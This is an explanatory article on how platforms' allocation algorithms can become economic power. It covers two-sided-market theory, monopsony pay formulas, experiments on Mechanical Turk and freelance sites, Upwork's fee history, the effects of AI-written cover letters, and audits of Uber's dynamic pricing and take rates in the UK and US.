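# Control over task allocation algorithms and the concentration of economic power

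## How deciding who gets the work can become economic power

An allocation algorithm is software that decides which workers, sellers, adverts or apps to put in front of each customer, in what order and often at what price. A ride-hailing app uses one to pick a driver for each passenger, an online marketplace to rank sellers of phone chargers, an ad exchange to choose an advert for a space on a web page, and an app store to order its search results. The firms that run this software are platforms, which bring together two or more groups, such as riders and drivers, and set the terms on which they deal. Rilinger (2024), in *Algorithmic Management and the Social Order of Digital Markets*, puts platforms' share of the world's retail sales in 2023 at nearly a fifth. AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with little supervision, have begun to make some of the same choices.

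Economists, courts and legislators disagree about whether control of task allocation software gives a firm lasting power over the people who depend on it for work or customers, or only a lead that a rival can take away.

### What the firm controls and what it does not own

A taxi company's strength lies in its cars and licences, and a rival has to buy its own to match it. Uber and Airbnb coordinate cars and flats that belong to other people, and Rilinger attributes all of their profit to this role as go-between. Uber's drivers have their own cars and could in principle switch to another app the same day, but Uber controls which nearby driver hears about each ride request.

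Ma's Harvard doctoral thesis, *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling* (2026), treats allocation as control over access. No shopper can read a million listings, so each sees only the few that the platform puts forward, and other sellers are effectively invisible to that shopper. Commission also controls access, though more crudely, because a high enough fee keeps some sellers off the platform altogether.

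Platforms differ greatly in how much they control who trades with whom. Uber matches drivers with passengers, and a driver can accept or decline a trip but cannot change its price or choose the route. On Craigslist, a largely unmoderated classified-ads site, buyers and sellers find each other and settle their own terms. *Online platforms* (Gawer and Srnicek, 2021), a study for the European Parliament, calls platforms private regulators of the people who do business on them, a description that fits Uber far better than Craigslist.

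Steering means using rankings, defaults or recommendations to move users towards the choice the platform prefers. A food app steers users when the first restaurant it shows is one that pays extra commission. Self-preferencing is steering users towards the platform's own products, as a supermarket does when it puts its own-label cereal at eye level.

*Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2023) models a single platform that knows every shopper's tastes and sells one sponsored slot per shopper. Shoppers can also buy directly from sellers, but looking around takes a little effort and they expect the sponsored product to suit them best. They therefore consider only the advertised brand and overlook any seller who refuses to pay for advertising. The platform ends up with most of the extra value that its matching creates. When the platform must also show unpaid listings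 with every seller's off-platform prices, both prices and the platform's fees fall, so part of the fee depends on withholding that information. The model has no competing platform, so it indicates what steering can earn when shoppers can't get the same information elsewhere.

### Why users stay

A platform has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. Hovenkamp (2025) gives the example of the telephone, which becomes more attractive as more people have one. The effect can also cross between groups, as when having more riders makes a ride-hailing app better for drivers, and vice versa.

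Multi-homing means using several competing platforms at once, and single-homing means using only one. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2003) gives the standard example, in which many shops accept both Visa and American Express and some shoppers carry both cards.

An outside option is what a worker, seller or developer would earn by leaving the platform. A restaurant that left a delivery app, for example, would still have its walk-in and phone orders. Peitz (2023), in *Governance and Regulation of Platforms*, points out that a platform can earn more by damaging its users' outside options. One way to do this is a price-parity clause, which forbids a seller to offer a lower price on a rival site or directly to customers.

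The take rate is the share of the customer's payment that the platform keeps. *Platform Behavior under Market Shocks* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) cites restaurant commissions as high as 30% during the Covid-19 pandemic, which would be $12 on a $40 order. The rate isn't fixed on every platform. Uber's share, for example, can differ from trip to trip.

A high take rate is not enough to show that a platform has power, and the theory of two-sided markets explains why. *Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2005) defines a market as two-sided when the amount of trade depends on both the platform's total charge and how it is split between the two groups. Sales tax doesn't meet this definition, because the price adjusts so that trade is the same whether the shop or the customer pays the tax. Card payments can meet it, because card networks often forbid shops to charge card users more, so the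 shop cannot pass its fee back to the customer who chose the card.

The split follows a logic that Peitz takes from the economist Mark Armstrong. Let a platform charge fees A₁ and A₂ to two groups, of which n₁ and n₂ people join, and suppose that serving them costs nothing. Its profit is A₁n₁ + A₂n₂. A small rise in A₁ changes that profit by

n₁ + A₁(∂n₁/∂A₁) + A₂(∂n₂/∂A₁).

The first two terms apply to any shop that raises its price. It earns more from each customer who stays, but it loses some customers. The third applies only to platforms. It is negative when the second group values having the first there, because losing some of the first group drives away some of the second. So a platform charges a low price, sometimes below cost, to the group that the other most wants to reach, and makes its money from the other group. Makers of video game consoles have long treated players as a loss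 leader and charged game developers royalties. Developers' fees are high partly because players' prices are low, so neither price can be understood alone.

### The lowest wage and the highest fee

Monopsony is the power of a buyer, here a buyer of labour, to pay less because sellers have few other places to go. The textbook case is the only hospital in a remote town, hiring nurses. Its wage follows from a short formula:

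w = MRP × e/(1 + e)

The marginal revenue product (MRP) is the revenue one more hour of work earns the buyer. The elasticity e measures how strongly labour supply responds to pay. If e is 4, a 1% rise in pay increases the hours supplied by 4%.

The formula comes from the cost of attracting one extra hour of work when everybody gets the same rate. Suppose a firm buys 100 hours at 16 an hour and e is 4. To get one more hour, or 1% more, it must raise pay by a quarter of a percent, or 0.04, on all 100 hours. The extra hour therefore costs about 16 + 4 = 20. If an hour of work earns the firm 20, it stops hiring there, and its workers get 16, or 80% of what they bring in. If e is 1, the firm stops at a wage of 10, because one more hour would cost 10 plus a rise of 0.10 on each of the other 100, and workers get 50%. As e grows very large, the wage approaches 20. This is the competitive case, which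 Rochet and Tirole describe in passing, where a firm that cuts its wage loses its workers.

A platform that uses an allocation algorithm may not have to pay everyone the same rate. If it can guess the least each worker would accept and offer exactly that, it can attract one more worker without raising everyone's pay. It would then hire more people, but its existing workers would earn less than the uniform wage w. Workers also have more alternatives over longer periods. Few drivers can find another job in an afternoon, but many can in a year, so a labor supply elasticity e that experimenters measure over a few days on an online task site will tend to overstate a platform's power over a few years.

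The second calculation concerns sellers. Suppose a seller earns 10 on each sale before fees, and platform A brings 100 customers. If the seller left A, 60 of them would buy the same thing through platform B, which charges a fee of 2. Leaving A would then earn the seller 60 × (10 − 2) = 480. Staying earns 100 × (10 − fee). The seller stays as long as the second figure is no smaller than the first, so A can charge up to 5.2. If none of the customers would follow the seller to B, A can charge up to 10, the whole margin. If all of them would, A can charge only 2, the same as B. In general, where s is the share of customers who would follow,

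highest fee = 10 − s × (10 − 2).

The seller can join both platforms in all of these cases, but that doesn't lower the fee. The fee falls when customers are willing to shop on both. *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Armstrong, 2005) models "competitive bottlenecks", in which one group wants to join every platform while members of the other settle on one. Competition Policy International explains that each platform then becomes the only way to reach the users who settled on it. The fee of 10 resembles a result in *Two-sided markets, competitive bottlenecks and exclusive contracts*, a later theoretical paper in which sellers join several platforms and end up with none of the gains from trade.

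In that model, the platforms compete hard for buyers and subsidise them to join, so a platform can have great power over its sellers and still make thin profits. The bottleneck also does not always hurt the side that multi-homes (uses several platforms). Belleflamme and Peitz (2018) compare markets before and after one side starts to multi-home, and find cases where that side or both sides gain.

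Card fees are an intermediate case. Rochet and Tirole note that when Visa lowers its fees to shops, shops become more tempted to refuse the more expensive American Express card, provided that many American Express holders also carry a Visa. The share who do corresponds to s. A platform can also raise the highest fee it can charge by lowering s, without improving its matches. A free-delivery subscription that stops customers from checking B, or a price-parity clause that removes their reason to, might cut s from 0.6 to 0.3, which would raise the highest fee from 5.2 to 7.6.

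### The case that such power is short-lived

Both calculations depend on alternatives, and according to an old argument in economics, the mere possibility of an alternative can be enough to keep prices down. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, considered markets that a newcomer can enter freely and leave without losing what it spent. If a firm in such a market charges well above cost, a newcomer can enter, undercut it, take the profit and leave. To prevent that, even a lone seller keeps its prices down. *William Baumol and Contestability*, a history of the idea, links it to Baumol's three decades of consulting for the telephone monopoly AT&T and describes how others later used it to justify deregulation. This history doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check how well the conditions hold in any given market.

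The argument is strong when applied to platforms. Installing a second app takes a minute, and a newcomer doesn't have to persuade anyone to give up the first. The economists David Evans and Richard Schmalensee base much of their case on this in the Cato Institute's *Debunking the Network Effects Bogeyman*. Conversable Economist's *Network Effects, Big Data, and Antitrust Issues for Big Tech* (2018), a blog post about their essay, gives the example of eBay, which looked like a giant in 2001 and soon fell behind Amazon. The GAI Report on the Digital Economy notes that Google started in 1998, long after AltaVista and Yahoo had become the leaders in search. Network effects can also run out. A PYMNTS article (2025) lists diminishing returns among the forces that offset them. In ride-hailing, for example, the second driver nearby shortens the wait far more than the twentieth.

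Several official and academic reviews of digital markets contradict this view, including the Crémer report for the European Commission and the Stigler report from the University of Chicago. *Does Antitrust Have Digital Blind Spots*, a law review article, summarises their shared theme as markets in which the winner takes all or most, protected by barriers of network effects, data and scale. For a platform, the weak point in Baumol's conditions is the cost of leaving the market. A new delivery app needs restaurants to attract diners and diners to attract restaurants. The usual solution, which Peitz calls divide and conquer, is to subsidise one group until the other joins. This can work, but if it fails, the app cannot recover the money it spent.

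The history of web companies overtaking one another is also less reassuring than people who cite it suggest. AltaVista, Yahoo and eBay all lost their lead in the early years of the web, but Amazon and Google, which overtook them, have lasted much longer, and the reviews now describe them as entrenched. This pattern is consistent with a market that was contestable only while it was young, or with one where the better product won and stayed better. The turnover around 2000 is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

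### What matching for revenue does to everyone else

Even a platform that nobody can displace might do little harm if its most profitable matches were also the best matches. *Disrupting Bipartite Trading Networks* (D'Amico-Wong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tests this in a theoretical model. Each buyer wants one item and already knows some sellers. The platform introduces buyers to more sellers, supply and demand set prices, and the platform earns a share of the price of every trade it arranges. Welfare is the total value that buyers place on what they buy.

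Suppose a platform earns a share of the price on each trade it arranges between two buyers, Beth and Adam, and two sellers. Beth already knows the first seller and values his item at 1, but she would pay only 0.1 for the second seller's item. Adam knows neither seller and values either item at 1. Total welfare is highest, at 2, if the platform introduces Adam to the second seller and leaves Beth to buy from the first. The platform then earns its share on a price of 1. It earns slightly more by introducing Adam to the first seller and Beth to the second. It then arranges both trades and earns its share on 1.1, but total welfare falls to 1.1. As the value Beth places on the second item approaches zero, the welfare loss approaches half.

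D'Amico-Wong and colleagues also prove that, in any market, revenue-maximising matching delivers at least 1/(H + 1) of the best possible welfare, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, with as many terms as there are buyers or sellers, whichever group is smaller. With 100 on the smaller side, that guarantees about 16%. This minimum doesn't predict the actual outcome, and the worst market they construct loses only half of the best possible welfare. When each buyer values all the sellers' goods equally, the matching that earns the most revenue also yields the most welfare. By this reasoning, a platform selling near-identical car trips has less room to profit from bad matches than one selling hotels or restaurants.

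This measure of welfare includes the platform's own revenue, so it doesn't show who gets the money. To study that question and what happens in a crisis, Wang and colleagues simulate an economy of ten buyers and ten sellers over twelve periods, with a shock in the middle that makes trading off the platform costly, as lockdowns did. A learning program sets the platform's fees, finding by trial and error which ones bring in the most revenue. During the shock, the platform keeps trade going that would otherwise stop, but it also raises its fees. The seller failure rate is 57% with the platform and 55% without one, and after the shock buyers and sellers together are worse off than if the platform had never existed.

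In the simulation, taxing the platform or capping only some of its fees achieves little, because the program moves the charge elsewhere. Something similar happened when Jersey City capped delivery commissions at 10%. The next day, Uber Eats added a $3 charge for customers and shrank the area it served. Freezing all fees at their pre-shock level while leaving the matching unregulated does help in the simulation. The platform can then earn more only by keeping more sellers in business to pay for membership, and it learns to send orders in a way that does so. Control over who gets the customer can therefore speed a recovery, provided the platform no longer controls its fees. The simulation has only ten buyers and no rival platform, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how large it would be.

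### Durable leverage and the evidence for it

Durable leverage is the ability to worsen terms for one side of a market for years without losing that side, despite new rivals or legal orders. It is narrower than size or market share. The European Union's Digital Markets Act applies to large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, that hold an "entrenched and durable position", but a firm could hold such a position for decades while treating its sellers well.

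The most direct evidence of this power would be a pay cut or fee increase that lasts several years while workers or sellers stay, even though a rival offers better terms. The comparison has to account for the business a platform brings. A seller with a margin of 10 per sale before fees keeps 600 on 100 sales at a fee of 4, but 650 on 130 sales at a fee of 5, and so is better off despite the higher fee. A firm also shows leverage if a court or city forces one charge down and the firm recovers the money through another, as in Jersey City. That response came within a day, though, so it is only early evidence of whether the leverage lasts for years.

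A firm's leverage is weak or temporary where terms improve soon after a rival arrives, where many sellers leave after a fee increase, or where an order from a court or regulator lastingly shifts money to the people it was meant to help. Heavy spending to keep customers also suggests weak or temporary leverage, since a firm without serious rivals has little need for such spending.

Workers staying and rivals staying out do not by themselves show that a leading company has economic power. Workers may stay because they are trapped or because they like the work. Rivals may stay out because barriers to entry are high, or because the market is what Baumol called contestable, with the leader's terms so good that nobody expects to profit by entering. These cases can be distinguished by watching how the leader's terms change. Under Baumol's argument, the terms stay good as long as the threat of entry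 is real, so a leader that worsens them year after year without attracting a rival faces little threat.

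## Freelance and microtask sites: experiments on steering and pay

Years of data on a platform's terms rarely show why workers stay, because pay, demand and the number of rival platforms tend to change together. Experiments on online work sites give cleaner evidence. The jobs are small and numerous, so researchers can change only the pay for a task or the freelancers a site recommends.

### What higher pay buys on Mechanical Turk

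On Amazon Mechanical Turk, people and firms known as requesters post small tasks, such as labelling a photo, at a fixed price that is often a few cents, and workers choose which ones to do. The site looks close to a textbook competitive market, with many requesters, free entry and workers who can switch tasks with a click.

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) found in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* that requesters have a great deal of power over pay. They used two methods to estimate how much more work a requester attracts by paying 1% more.

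The first used a large set of task listings that the team had scraped from the site to test whether tasks with higher pay filled faster. A direct comparison would mislead, because requesters may pay more for longer or duller tasks, which fill slowly whatever the pay. The team therefore used machine learning to predict each task's pay from its listed features, and separately to predict how long it would take to fill. They then checked whether tasks that paid more than predicted also filled faster than predicted. This method, called double machine learning after its two predictions, can still go wrong if something missing from the data, such as confusing instructions, affects both pay and speed.

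The second avoids that problem because Dube and colleagues reanalysed five experiments on the site in which researchers had set payments at random, so pay was unrelated to how unpleasant the task was.

Both methods gave an elasticity of around 0.1, with little variation. This means a requester who doubles the pay gets only about 7% more work, and one who halves it gets about 7% less. Under the monopsony formula, a profit-maximising requester would pay workers 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, of what their work brings in. With an elasticity of 4, they would receive 80%.

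The 9% is what the formula allows requesters to pay, and they may well pay more out of fairness or habit. Short-run estimates like this one also tend to overstate requesters' power over several years.

Pay has little effect on how many workers a requester attracts on Mechanical Turk, despite the site's many requesters, because workers can't easily compare it. They choose from a long, changing list of tasks, and they can't tell the hourly pay from the price per task until they have done a few. Kingsley, Gray and Suri, in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets*, attribute requesters' power to frictions of this kind. Free entry doesn't remove these frictions. A new requester who offers 20% more than everyone else attracts hardly any extra workers, and so has little reason to make the offer.

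This power belongs to requesters, as Suresh Naidu, a co-author of the study, explains in *Online labor markets may look competitive. They aren't* (Good Authority, 2018). Amazon runs the site and earns a commission from requesters, but the estimates don't show how far it could raise that commission. To find out, Amazon would have to raise it for everyone and count how many requesters and workers left. Workers who overlook a 10% difference between two tasks might still leave if every task paid 10% less. Amazon does have a large indirect influence on requesters' power because it designs the task list. If it displayed typical hourly earnings next to each task, workers could compare pay more easily and the elasticity would probably rise.

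### Recommendations that employers follow

Freelance sites handle larger jobs, such as building a website. An employer posts a job, freelancers apply with a price and a short letter, and the site ranks the applications. The site has a stake in who gets hired. Barach and colleagues note in their slides that it may earn a bigger cut from some freelancers and spend less on customer service for others. An employer who has a bad experience may also stop hiring on the site, which leaves less work for other freelancers as well.

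Barach, Golden and Horton (2019), in *Steering in Online Markets*, report an experiment in which an online labour market offered some employers a money-back guarantee on freelancers it had selected. The guarantee strongly shifted hiring towards those freelancers but didn't increase hiring overall, which suggests that fear of wasting money wasn't what kept hesitant employers from hiring.

That left two explanations for the shift. Employers might have valued the insurance, or they might have taken the guarantee as a sign that the site thought these freelancers were better. In a follow-up experiment, the site recommended the freelancers it would have guaranteed, without offering the guarantee. This steered employers just as effectively, so they were responding to the site's opinion of the freelancers.

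This gives a site a lot of power over freelancers. Total hiring did not rise, so recommended freelancers got jobs largely at the expense of others. The result also supports an assumption in Bergemann and Bonatti's model of sponsored slots, that shoppers expect the product a platform promotes to suit them best. But the experiment's recommendations were honest, in that the site would have staked its own money on the people it recommended. Employers might learn to ignore a site that sold its recommendations to the highest bidder, but neither experiment tested how quickly.

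### Leakage

A site that introduces employers to freelancers can lose their business once they have met. Edelman and Hu (2016), in *Disintermediation in Two-Sided Marketplaces*, describe users who find each other on a marketplace and then do later jobs, or the first one, without paying its fees. Economists call this disintermediation, or leakage. Gu (2021), in *Technology and Disintermediation in Online Marketplaces*, cites a survey on one of the largest freelance sites in which about 90% of transactions involved disintermediation after the site had made the match. This suggests that leakage is routine, but it doesn't mean that the site loses 90% of its revenue, since a pair may do some of their work on the site and some off it.

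A client and freelancer will leave a site when the fees they would save exceed what staying is worth to them. Suppose they expect to do $20,000 more work together and the site's combined fees are 10%, so leaving would save them $2,000. They would lose the site's payment protection and the ratings they would have earned, and they would risk a ban. If avoiding all this is worth $1,500 to them, the site can keep them only with a fee below 1,500/20,000, or 7.5%. If they expected just $10,000 of further work, it could charge up to 15%. A freelance site therefore has less power to keep the long relationships that bring in the most money than to keep people who have just met.

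*Trust and Disintermediation* reports a randomised trial on an online freelance marketplace, which Gu and Zhu (2018) date to February and March 2015 in *A Randomized Control Trial of User Trust on an Online Two-Sided Marketplace*. Greater trust led employers to hire more high-quality freelancers. Once trust was high enough, however, more employers and freelancers took their business off the site, since they no longer needed to pay for its protection. This offset the revenue the site had gained from the better hires.

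Upwork, one of the largest freelance sites, tries to keep clients and freelancers from taking their business elsewhere. Its annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K*, describes how the company holds clients' payments in escrow until they approve the work, and how it settles disputes. Upwork also charges clients a conversion fee if they want to hire someone they found there outside the site. One freelancer on Upwork's forum, who was earning close to $100,000 a year through the site, was happy to pay 10% as a finder's fee for new clients but resented paying it on old ones, and planned to move them off the site as soon as a two-year lock-in ended.

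Ratings tie freelancers to a site more than escrow does, because other firms also sell escrow. A freelancer's Upwork profile displays client feedback, hours billed, completed projects and total earnings on the site. A designer with five years of good reviews who moves to a rival starts there with none. Sites use these records to decide which freelancers clients see. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) reports that the software on Freelancer.com, another large site, ranks applicants mostly by their reputation and past performance there and ignores their price and cover letter. A freelancer can easily join a second site, but may get very little work from it.

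Even so, leakage limits what Upwork can charge. The company told investors that customers circumvent it, that the losses are difficult or impossible to measure, and that some past changes to its pricing and services increased circumvention. It expects more circumvention in a downturn, when customers watch costs more closely.

### Upwork's fees from 2016 to 2026

Until May 2016 Upwork took a flat 10% of freelancers' earnings, according to HackerNoon's *Upwork Fees Are Basically Vibes Now*. It then switched to a sliding scale that began at 20% with each new client and fell to 5% on billings above $10,000 with that client. Lowering the fee as billings grow makes sense as a way to limit leakage, because it gives freelancers less reason to take established clients off the site. Few freelancers could expect to reach the lowest rate. A writer for The Staffing Stream divided the roughly $1 billion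 that clients spent in 2015 by $10,000 and got an upper limit of 100,000 people, about 1% of the site's freelancers.

In 2023 Upwork went back to a 10% fee for all freelancers and announced a new charge to clients of up to $4.95 per contract (Upwork 2023). TechWombat's *Upwork Scraps Sliding Fee Structure, Reenacts 10% Flat Fee for All Freelancers* points out that the freelancer's fee had only returned to its level before 2016. The change halved the fee at the start of a client relationship but doubled it in the later stages, from $50 to $100 on each further $1,000. The increase therefore fell on the freelancers with the most to gain from leaving the platform.

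Since May 2025, Upwork has charged freelancers a fee of 0% to 15%, depending on the contract. It describes the factors behind the fee only in general terms, as supporting "a balanced and competitive environment" across types of work. Freelancers see the rate before they commit, and it stays fixed for that contract. Jobbers' *Freelance Platform Fees Comparison Calculator [2026]*, which comes from a competitor, lists a client fee of up to 7.99% of each payment and a charge of $0.99 to $14.99 per new contract. At the top rates, excluding the contract charge, a client pays $107.99 for $100 of work and the freelancer gets $85, so Upwork keeps about 21% of what the client pays.

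Freelancers also buy Connects, tokens they need to bid for jobs and advertise themselves on the site. Market Inference (2026) puts the marketplace take rate at 18.7% for 2025 and attributes the rise to advertising and similar products. For the third quarter of 2026, Upwork (2026) reported revenue of $186 million on $914 million of transactions, about 20%, but this includes its separate business for large companies, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

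Upwork's rising share of customer spending would be stronger evidence of durable leverage if that spending had held up. Customers spent $4.0 billion through Upwork in 2025, or about $1 billion a quarter, and spending in the third quarter of 2026 was roughly 9% below that average. Higher charges may have driven some customers away. Another possible cause is AI that does the work itself, which Upwork lists among its competitors. Upwork clearly earns more from each dollar spent, but its accounts can't show whether freelancers put up with this because they have nowhere better to go.

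### When everyone's application is well written

AI writing tools have changed how employers choose freelancers, and this affects how much employers depend on the site. Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com between 2021 and mid-2024. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Before the release, an application letter one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a freelancer's chance of being chosen as much as a bid $26 lower, other things equal. Afterwards this premium fell sharply.

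To estimate how hiring changes when cover letters no longer set able workers apart, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated it without letters. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often, the least able fifth were hired 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so without letters to distinguish them they lost to lower bids. The simulation covers only this effect of AI and leaves out others, such as any gain in how fast freelancers work.

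*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines how employers behaved after Freelancer.com launched an AI cover letter writer in April 2023. The link between a tailored letter and a callback (the employer contacting the applicant) weakened by 52%, while the link between callbacks and the site's own reputation score strengthened by 22%. Total hiring and wages showed no clear change in the following months. GPT-4, a more capable general model, had come out a month before the launch, so the site's tool may not explain the whole shift.

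When cover letters stop helping employers tell applicants apart, reputation scores count for more. This gives Freelancer.com more power, even if nobody planned it, because the site calculates the scores from work done there and freelancers can't take them to a rival. Established freelancers have more to lose by leaving, and newcomers find it harder to start. Relying more on the scores doesn't necessarily help employers choose better. In Galdin and Silbert's estimates, reputation and workers' other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in their ability.

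More applications can also mean more income for the site. At the time of the launch, free members of Freelancer.com could submit six bids a month, while a plan costing $8.95 a month allowed 100 and included the AI writer. After ChatGPT, the average application was less than half as likely to succeed, so a freelancer who wanted as much work as before had good reason to pay for a larger plan.

Upwork says better search and recommendations, largely the work of AI, added more than $100 million in spending in 2025, or about 2.5% of the total. The guarantee experiment gives some reason for caution about this figure, because it moved hires from one freelancer to another without adding any. Upwork's figure also doesn't show which freelancers gained. In August 2026 the company opened a connection that lets clients' AI agents draft job posts and search for freelancers. An agent that reads all 63 applications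 might be less influenced by their order than a busy employer, but Upwork would still decide which freelancers its search returned.

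## Uber: who gets the trip and how the fare is split

Uber is much less likely than a freelance site to lose customers and workers who start dealing with each other directly. A client who finds a good designer has good reason to hire the same person again, but a passenger leaving an airport wants the nearest free car, and the next trip will almost always be with a different driver. Few drivers can build up customers of their own, so their income depends on which trips the app offers them and how much it pays for each.

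Uber used to take a fixed percentage of every fare. It now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip and says little about the difference between them. Most of what outsiders know about that difference comes from drivers who shared their own records.

### From request to payout

When a passenger enters a destination, Uber's software quotes a price. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) lists some of the factors behind the quote, including traffic, weather, the number of drivers nearby and how long a particular driver would take to arrive. If the passenger books, the software picks a driver and sends an offer showing the pay, the pick-up point and the destination. The driver has a few seconds to accept. If they decline, the software offers the trip to someone else. The offer doesn't show what the passenger is paying. *Not Even Nice Work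 If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that Uber forbids drivers in the UK to ask.

In Uber's early years in the UK, the fare depended on time and distance, and Uber kept 20% of it, later 25%. At 25%, a driver got £15 from a £20 fare, and would have got £19.50 if Uber had raised the fare to £26. Under the new system, Uber can charge £26 and still offer the driver £15, keeping £11, or 42% of the fare. On some trips, it instead pays the driver more than the passenger paid.

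The fixed commission therefore prevented Uber from charging passengers more without paying drivers more, and drivers had little reason to object to high fares. Uber's UK help page for drivers now says there is "no longer a direct link" between what passengers pay and what drivers receive.

In the US, Uber began quoting passengers algorithmic prices around 2016 but kept paying drivers set rates for time and distance. In 2022 it extended algorithmic pricing to drivers' pay in several large cities, as The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reported. Uber introduced the UK version, which it calls dynamic pricing, in London in February 2023 and extended it to the rest of the country by that summer.

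Uber presented the American change as a gain in transparency, which was partly true. Most drivers had previously accepted trips without knowing the fare or the destination, and had long asked for both. They now know more about their own pay before they accept a trip, but less about how it compares with the fare.

Setting pay trip by trip also lets Uber pay different drivers different amounts. In a call with investors, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, described the aim as "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' past behaviour. Uber can then attract more drivers without raising pay for the rest.

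### The Oxford audit

British and European data protection law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds on them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that supports gig workers, made such requests for 258 UK drivers, and Binns and colleagues at Oxford used the replies to reconstruct more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. Each reply contained 40 or more files, and trips and payments had no shared identifier, so the team matched them by timestamp and then worked out Uber's share of each fare. Because the records came from Uber's own systems, they are better evidence than the screenshots many outside audits rely on.

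The team measured hourly pay in two ways because Uber and the British courts disagree about when a driver is working. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that working time includes waiting for an offer with the app on. Uber still pays only from the moment a driver accepts a trip until the drop-off. Counting all the time on the app, average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, a drop of 14% after inflation. Counting only the time Uber pays for, it fell from £37.01 to £35.91, or 3%. These pay figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs.

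Drivers spent about 60% of their time on a job before the change (hourly pay including waits divided by hourly pay while working, 22.20/37.01) and about 53% after it. Roughly four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits, and the rest from lower pay while working. In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting than carrying passengers.

Recruitment, rather than the pricing algorithm, could explain drivers' longer waits. Drivers who discussed the results with the researchers blamed a recruitment drive, and one put the number of new drivers at 10,000. Uber has good reason to recruit, because waiting drivers shorten passengers' waits and cost the company almost nothing. By recruiting more drivers, it can lower what they earn per hour on the app without cutting the pay for any trip.

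Uber's median take rate rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it was above 50%. The mean stayed at 25%, which supports Uber's statement that its share has been stable. But a mean that counts every trip equally can be lower than Uber's share of total fares. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare, its mean take rate is 25%, but it has kept £13 of £40, or 32.5%. Binns and colleagues think something like this happened, because Uber's revenue per driver hour, after paying the driver, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70.

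The 38% rise is weaker evidence than it looks. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, and Uber's commission was still 20% for the first of those years. Retail prices also rose by about a quarter between the two periods, and the paper mentions an inflation adjustment for hourly pay but none for this figure. If it wasn't adjusted, the higher commission and general inflation could explain most of the rise. The year before dynamic pricing, February 2022 to February 2023, would be a more useful comparison, but the data Uber supplied for that year didn't show what passengers had paid.

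In the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025), Binns says that the more the customer pays, the less the driver earns per minute. The paper sorts trips by Uber's cut to show this. Sorting this way puts high fares and low pay together at one end, so some of the pattern would appear even if fares and pay varied independently.

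To test whether pay had become harder to predict, Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another year from over 60 details, such as distance and time of day. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. Models trained on 2021 trips predicted 2022 pay well, scoring 0.84. Models trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 pay, far worse than guessing the average. The researchers conclude that what drivers had learned over the years about good times and places to work may no longer help them.

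Other results in the same table make this less certain. Data from 2019 predicted pay in 2024 almost as well (0.83) as data from 2021 predicted pay in 2022, which should not have happened if dynamic pricing had made old knowledge useless. The models may have done poorly because of something peculiar to the 2022 data, in which Uber had changed the meaning of at least one field. By 2024, the previous year's data predicted pay very well again (0.89). The safest reading is that pay was sharply disrupted and then settled into patterns that an experienced driver could learn.

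The gap between drivers also widened. Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year before and the full year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before, and the gap between them narrowed somewhat towards the end of 2024. Hours and experience didn't explain who gained, although those who did accepted slightly more of the trips they were offered. Several drivers suspected that refusing trips brought fewer offers, which would make the freedom to decline much less valuable, but this can't be confirmed from the data.

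The 258 participants, out of roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, all volunteered through a campaigning organisation, so drivers with grievances are probably overrepresented. The study also has no control group of drivers who stayed on the old system. Comparing cities that switched early with cities that switched late might have provided one, but Uber never published the dates.

### How much Uber keeps in the United States

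American drivers have no equivalent national right to their data, and the US samples are much smaller. The best-known estimates come from Len Sherman of Columbia Business School. His 2025 study used 24,532 trips by a single driver and found that Uber's share rose from 32% in 2022 to 42% by the end of 2024.

In 2026 Sherman extended the work to three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, with about 50,000 trips over nine years. According to Business Insider's *Uber’s Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026), Uber took no more than 20% of their fares a decade ago and more than 50% in some cities in 2026. Uber's share began to rise in 2019, when the company cut drivers' rates, and rose sharply after the 2022 change. Because the data follow the same people for nine years, a change in who drives can't explain the trend. But three drivers can't represent the whole country, and these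 three came to Sherman through GigU, an app for drivers who track their earnings closely.

Two other projects help check the figures. FairFare, a tool that drivers in Colorado and elsewhere use to pool their trip records, had gathered more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers by early 2025. Its findings influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a trip. Princeton University's Workers' Algorithm Observatory analysed trip data from Oregon for Consumer Reports and found that, on average, Uber kept 44% of what passengers paid and Lyft, its main US rival, kept 52%.

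Consumer Reports also ran its own tests in March and April 2026. In Portland, Oregon, volunteers booked rides with drivers from a local drivers' union, and the organisation compared the passengers' and drivers' receipts. Uber and Lyft kept between 43% and 49.5% of the fares. Uber objected that the drivers were waiting close to the passengers, which made the pick-up journeys unusually short and may have reduced the drivers' pay. That criticism is fair, but the Oregon trip data doesn't have this problem and gives a similar result.

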